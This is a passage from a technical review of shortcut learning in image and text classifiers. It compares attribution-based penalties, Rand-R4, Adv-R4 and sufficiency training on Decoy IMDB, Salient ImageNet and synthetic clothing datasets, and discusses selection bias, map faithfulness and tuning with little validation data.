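The BERT experiment used Decoy IMDB, a set of film reviews in which the word "spielberg" or "jonah" indicates during training whether a review is positive or negative. After ordinary training, BERT's accuracy on the worst group was 0.1%, so it relied almost completely on the names. The gradient penalty raised this accuracy to 64.7 ± 19.7%, Rand-R4 to 74.0 ± 5.4% and Adv-R4 to 83.0 ± 12.3%. The difference between the last two is smaller than Adv-R4's standard deviation.

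The ResNet-18 experiments used Salient ImageNet and measured relative core sensitivity. This measure compares a network's accuracy when random noise covers the irrelevant region with its accuracy when noise covers the core region. The score is the gap between the two accuracies as a percentage of the largest gap possible given their average. The best score is 100, and a network that is equally accurate in both cases scores 0.

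| Training of ResNet-18 | Paper | Accuracy | Relative core sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Heo and colleagues | 96.4% | 47.9 |
| Gradient penalty | Heo and colleagues | 88.3% | 52.5 |
| PGD-Ex | Heo and colleagues | 93.8% | 58.7 |
| PGD-Ex with gradient penalty | Heo and colleagues | 94.6% | 65.0 |
| Ordinary | Ghitu and colleagues | 99.1% | 48.5 |
| Gradient penalty | Ghitu and colleagues | 95.5% | 51.6 |
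| Rand-R4 | Ghitu and colleagues | 98.2% | 62.4 |
| Adv-R4 | Ghitu and colleagues | 99.1% | 68.5 |

Adv-R4 matched the accuracy of ordinary training and relied more on the core region. Its score is 3.5 points above the best in the earlier paper, but the comparison is only rough because ordinary training reached different accuracies in the two papers. Neither paper reports the spread of these results.

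A network can score well on this measure and still fail in the worst case, because the measure does not test the most harmful change. Random noise also rarely resembles the actual shortcut, such as a particular background.

### Plausible maps without changed behaviour

The gradient penalty is based on the idea that a network with a better attribution map will also make better decisions. Dembinsky and colleagues tested this on their clothing images, where they could control exactly how strongly the shortcut predicted the label.

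Each data set had 20,000 training images in ten classes. The shortcut (a coloured square, a type of background or a colour cast) matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of them. One test set kept the same match, while in another the shortcut was random and so matched 10% of the time. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. They compared four additions to the ordinary loss:

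- Sufficiency also trains the network to classify the garment alone, with everything else replaced by the average background colour.
- Uncertainty trains the network to assign equal probabilities to all classes when the garment is hidden.
- Invariance penalises the share of the input gradient that falls outside the garment.
- Alignment rewards a gradient map that matches the shape of the garment.

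Sufficiency raised accuracy with a random shortcut the most, by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, while invariance and alignment raised it by at most 1.6 points. However, invariance and alignment raised the share of attribution that fell on the garment by up to 14 points on average, much more than sufficiency did.

To see what the networks used, the researchers also showed them the garment alone and the shortcut alone. Sufficiency had the most consistent effect, especially with coloured squares and strongly correlated backgrounds. It raised accuracy on the garments and made accuracy on the shortcuts less dominant. Invariance and alignment produced smaller, less regular changes. A map that highlights the garment is therefore weak evidence that the network has stopped using the shortcut.

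The reported gains are probably somewhat too high. For each data set, the results are for the one of five penalty strengths that gave the highest accuracy on the random-shortcut test images, and the gain is measured on those same images. The best of five equally good settings will on average appear 1.16 standard errors better than it is. If the standard error is one point, a useless penalty would appear to gain about 1.2 points. This could account for much of the 1.6-point gain, but not for all of the 4.8-point gain.

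The form of the penalty may also explain part of the result. Both invariance and alignment first rescale the gradient map, so only its relative values matter. Suppose the output has a slope of 1 along both a garment feature and a shortcut feature, so that half of the attribution is on the shortcut. If the network raises the slope of the garment feature to 9, the shortcut's share falls to 10%, but changing the shortcut still moves the output as much as before. The penalty of Ross and colleagues would not decrease in this case, because it uses the actual size of the masked gradient.

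Dembinsky and colleagues also checked whether the maps were faithful, meaning that pixels with high scores affect the prediction. They removed pixels from the highest score down and from the lowest up, and compared how many could be removed before the predicted class changed. When backgrounds matched the class 95% of the time, sufficiency improved accuracy and increased reliance on the garment, but all six types of attribution map became less faithful.

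A faithful attribution map does not prove that a network uses the right evidence. If a network relies on a coloured square, a map that highlights the square can be very faithful. After training, the map may shift to the garment faster than the network's behaviour does.

The study did not test any certified training, and its attribution penalties apply only at the training images. It therefore gives no direct evidence about Cert-R4, which limits the gradient throughout a box. Its results agree with those of Heo and colleagues on Plant and ISIC, where training on changed images with PGD-Ex or IBP-Ex also gave higher worst-group accuracy than the gradient penalty.

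### Choosing a method with little data

All these methods have settings to tune, such as the strength of a penalty or the radius. For Decoy MNIST, Heo and colleagues tuned these settings on validation images where the decoy was already misleading. This makes it easy to see which settings suppress the shortcut, but a hospital, for example, may have no such images.

Delzer and Bender (2026) removed this advantage in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They compared five methods for correcting image classifiers when there was very little data and a very strong shortcut was also present in the validation images. None of the methods provides certificates.

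Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It alters images to change the network's prediction and adds them to the training data. Like sufficiency training, it changes the evidence available during training instead of only penalising an attribution map.

Four of the five methods also need labels marking which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain these labels automatically by grouping similar attribution maps, but this worked poorly when the features were complex or one group was very small. They also found that having so few examples from the small groups made the validation images unreliable for choosing the best settings.

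If every patched lesion in the validation set is benign, ordinary accuracy can't show whether the network relies on the patch. But with a mask for each patch, a program can compute the share of predictions certified to stay the same under every permitted change to the patch, without any images of patched cancers. Researchers could use this share to choose settings, but they would also need to check accuracy on the core evidence, because a network that always answers "benign" would get a perfect share.
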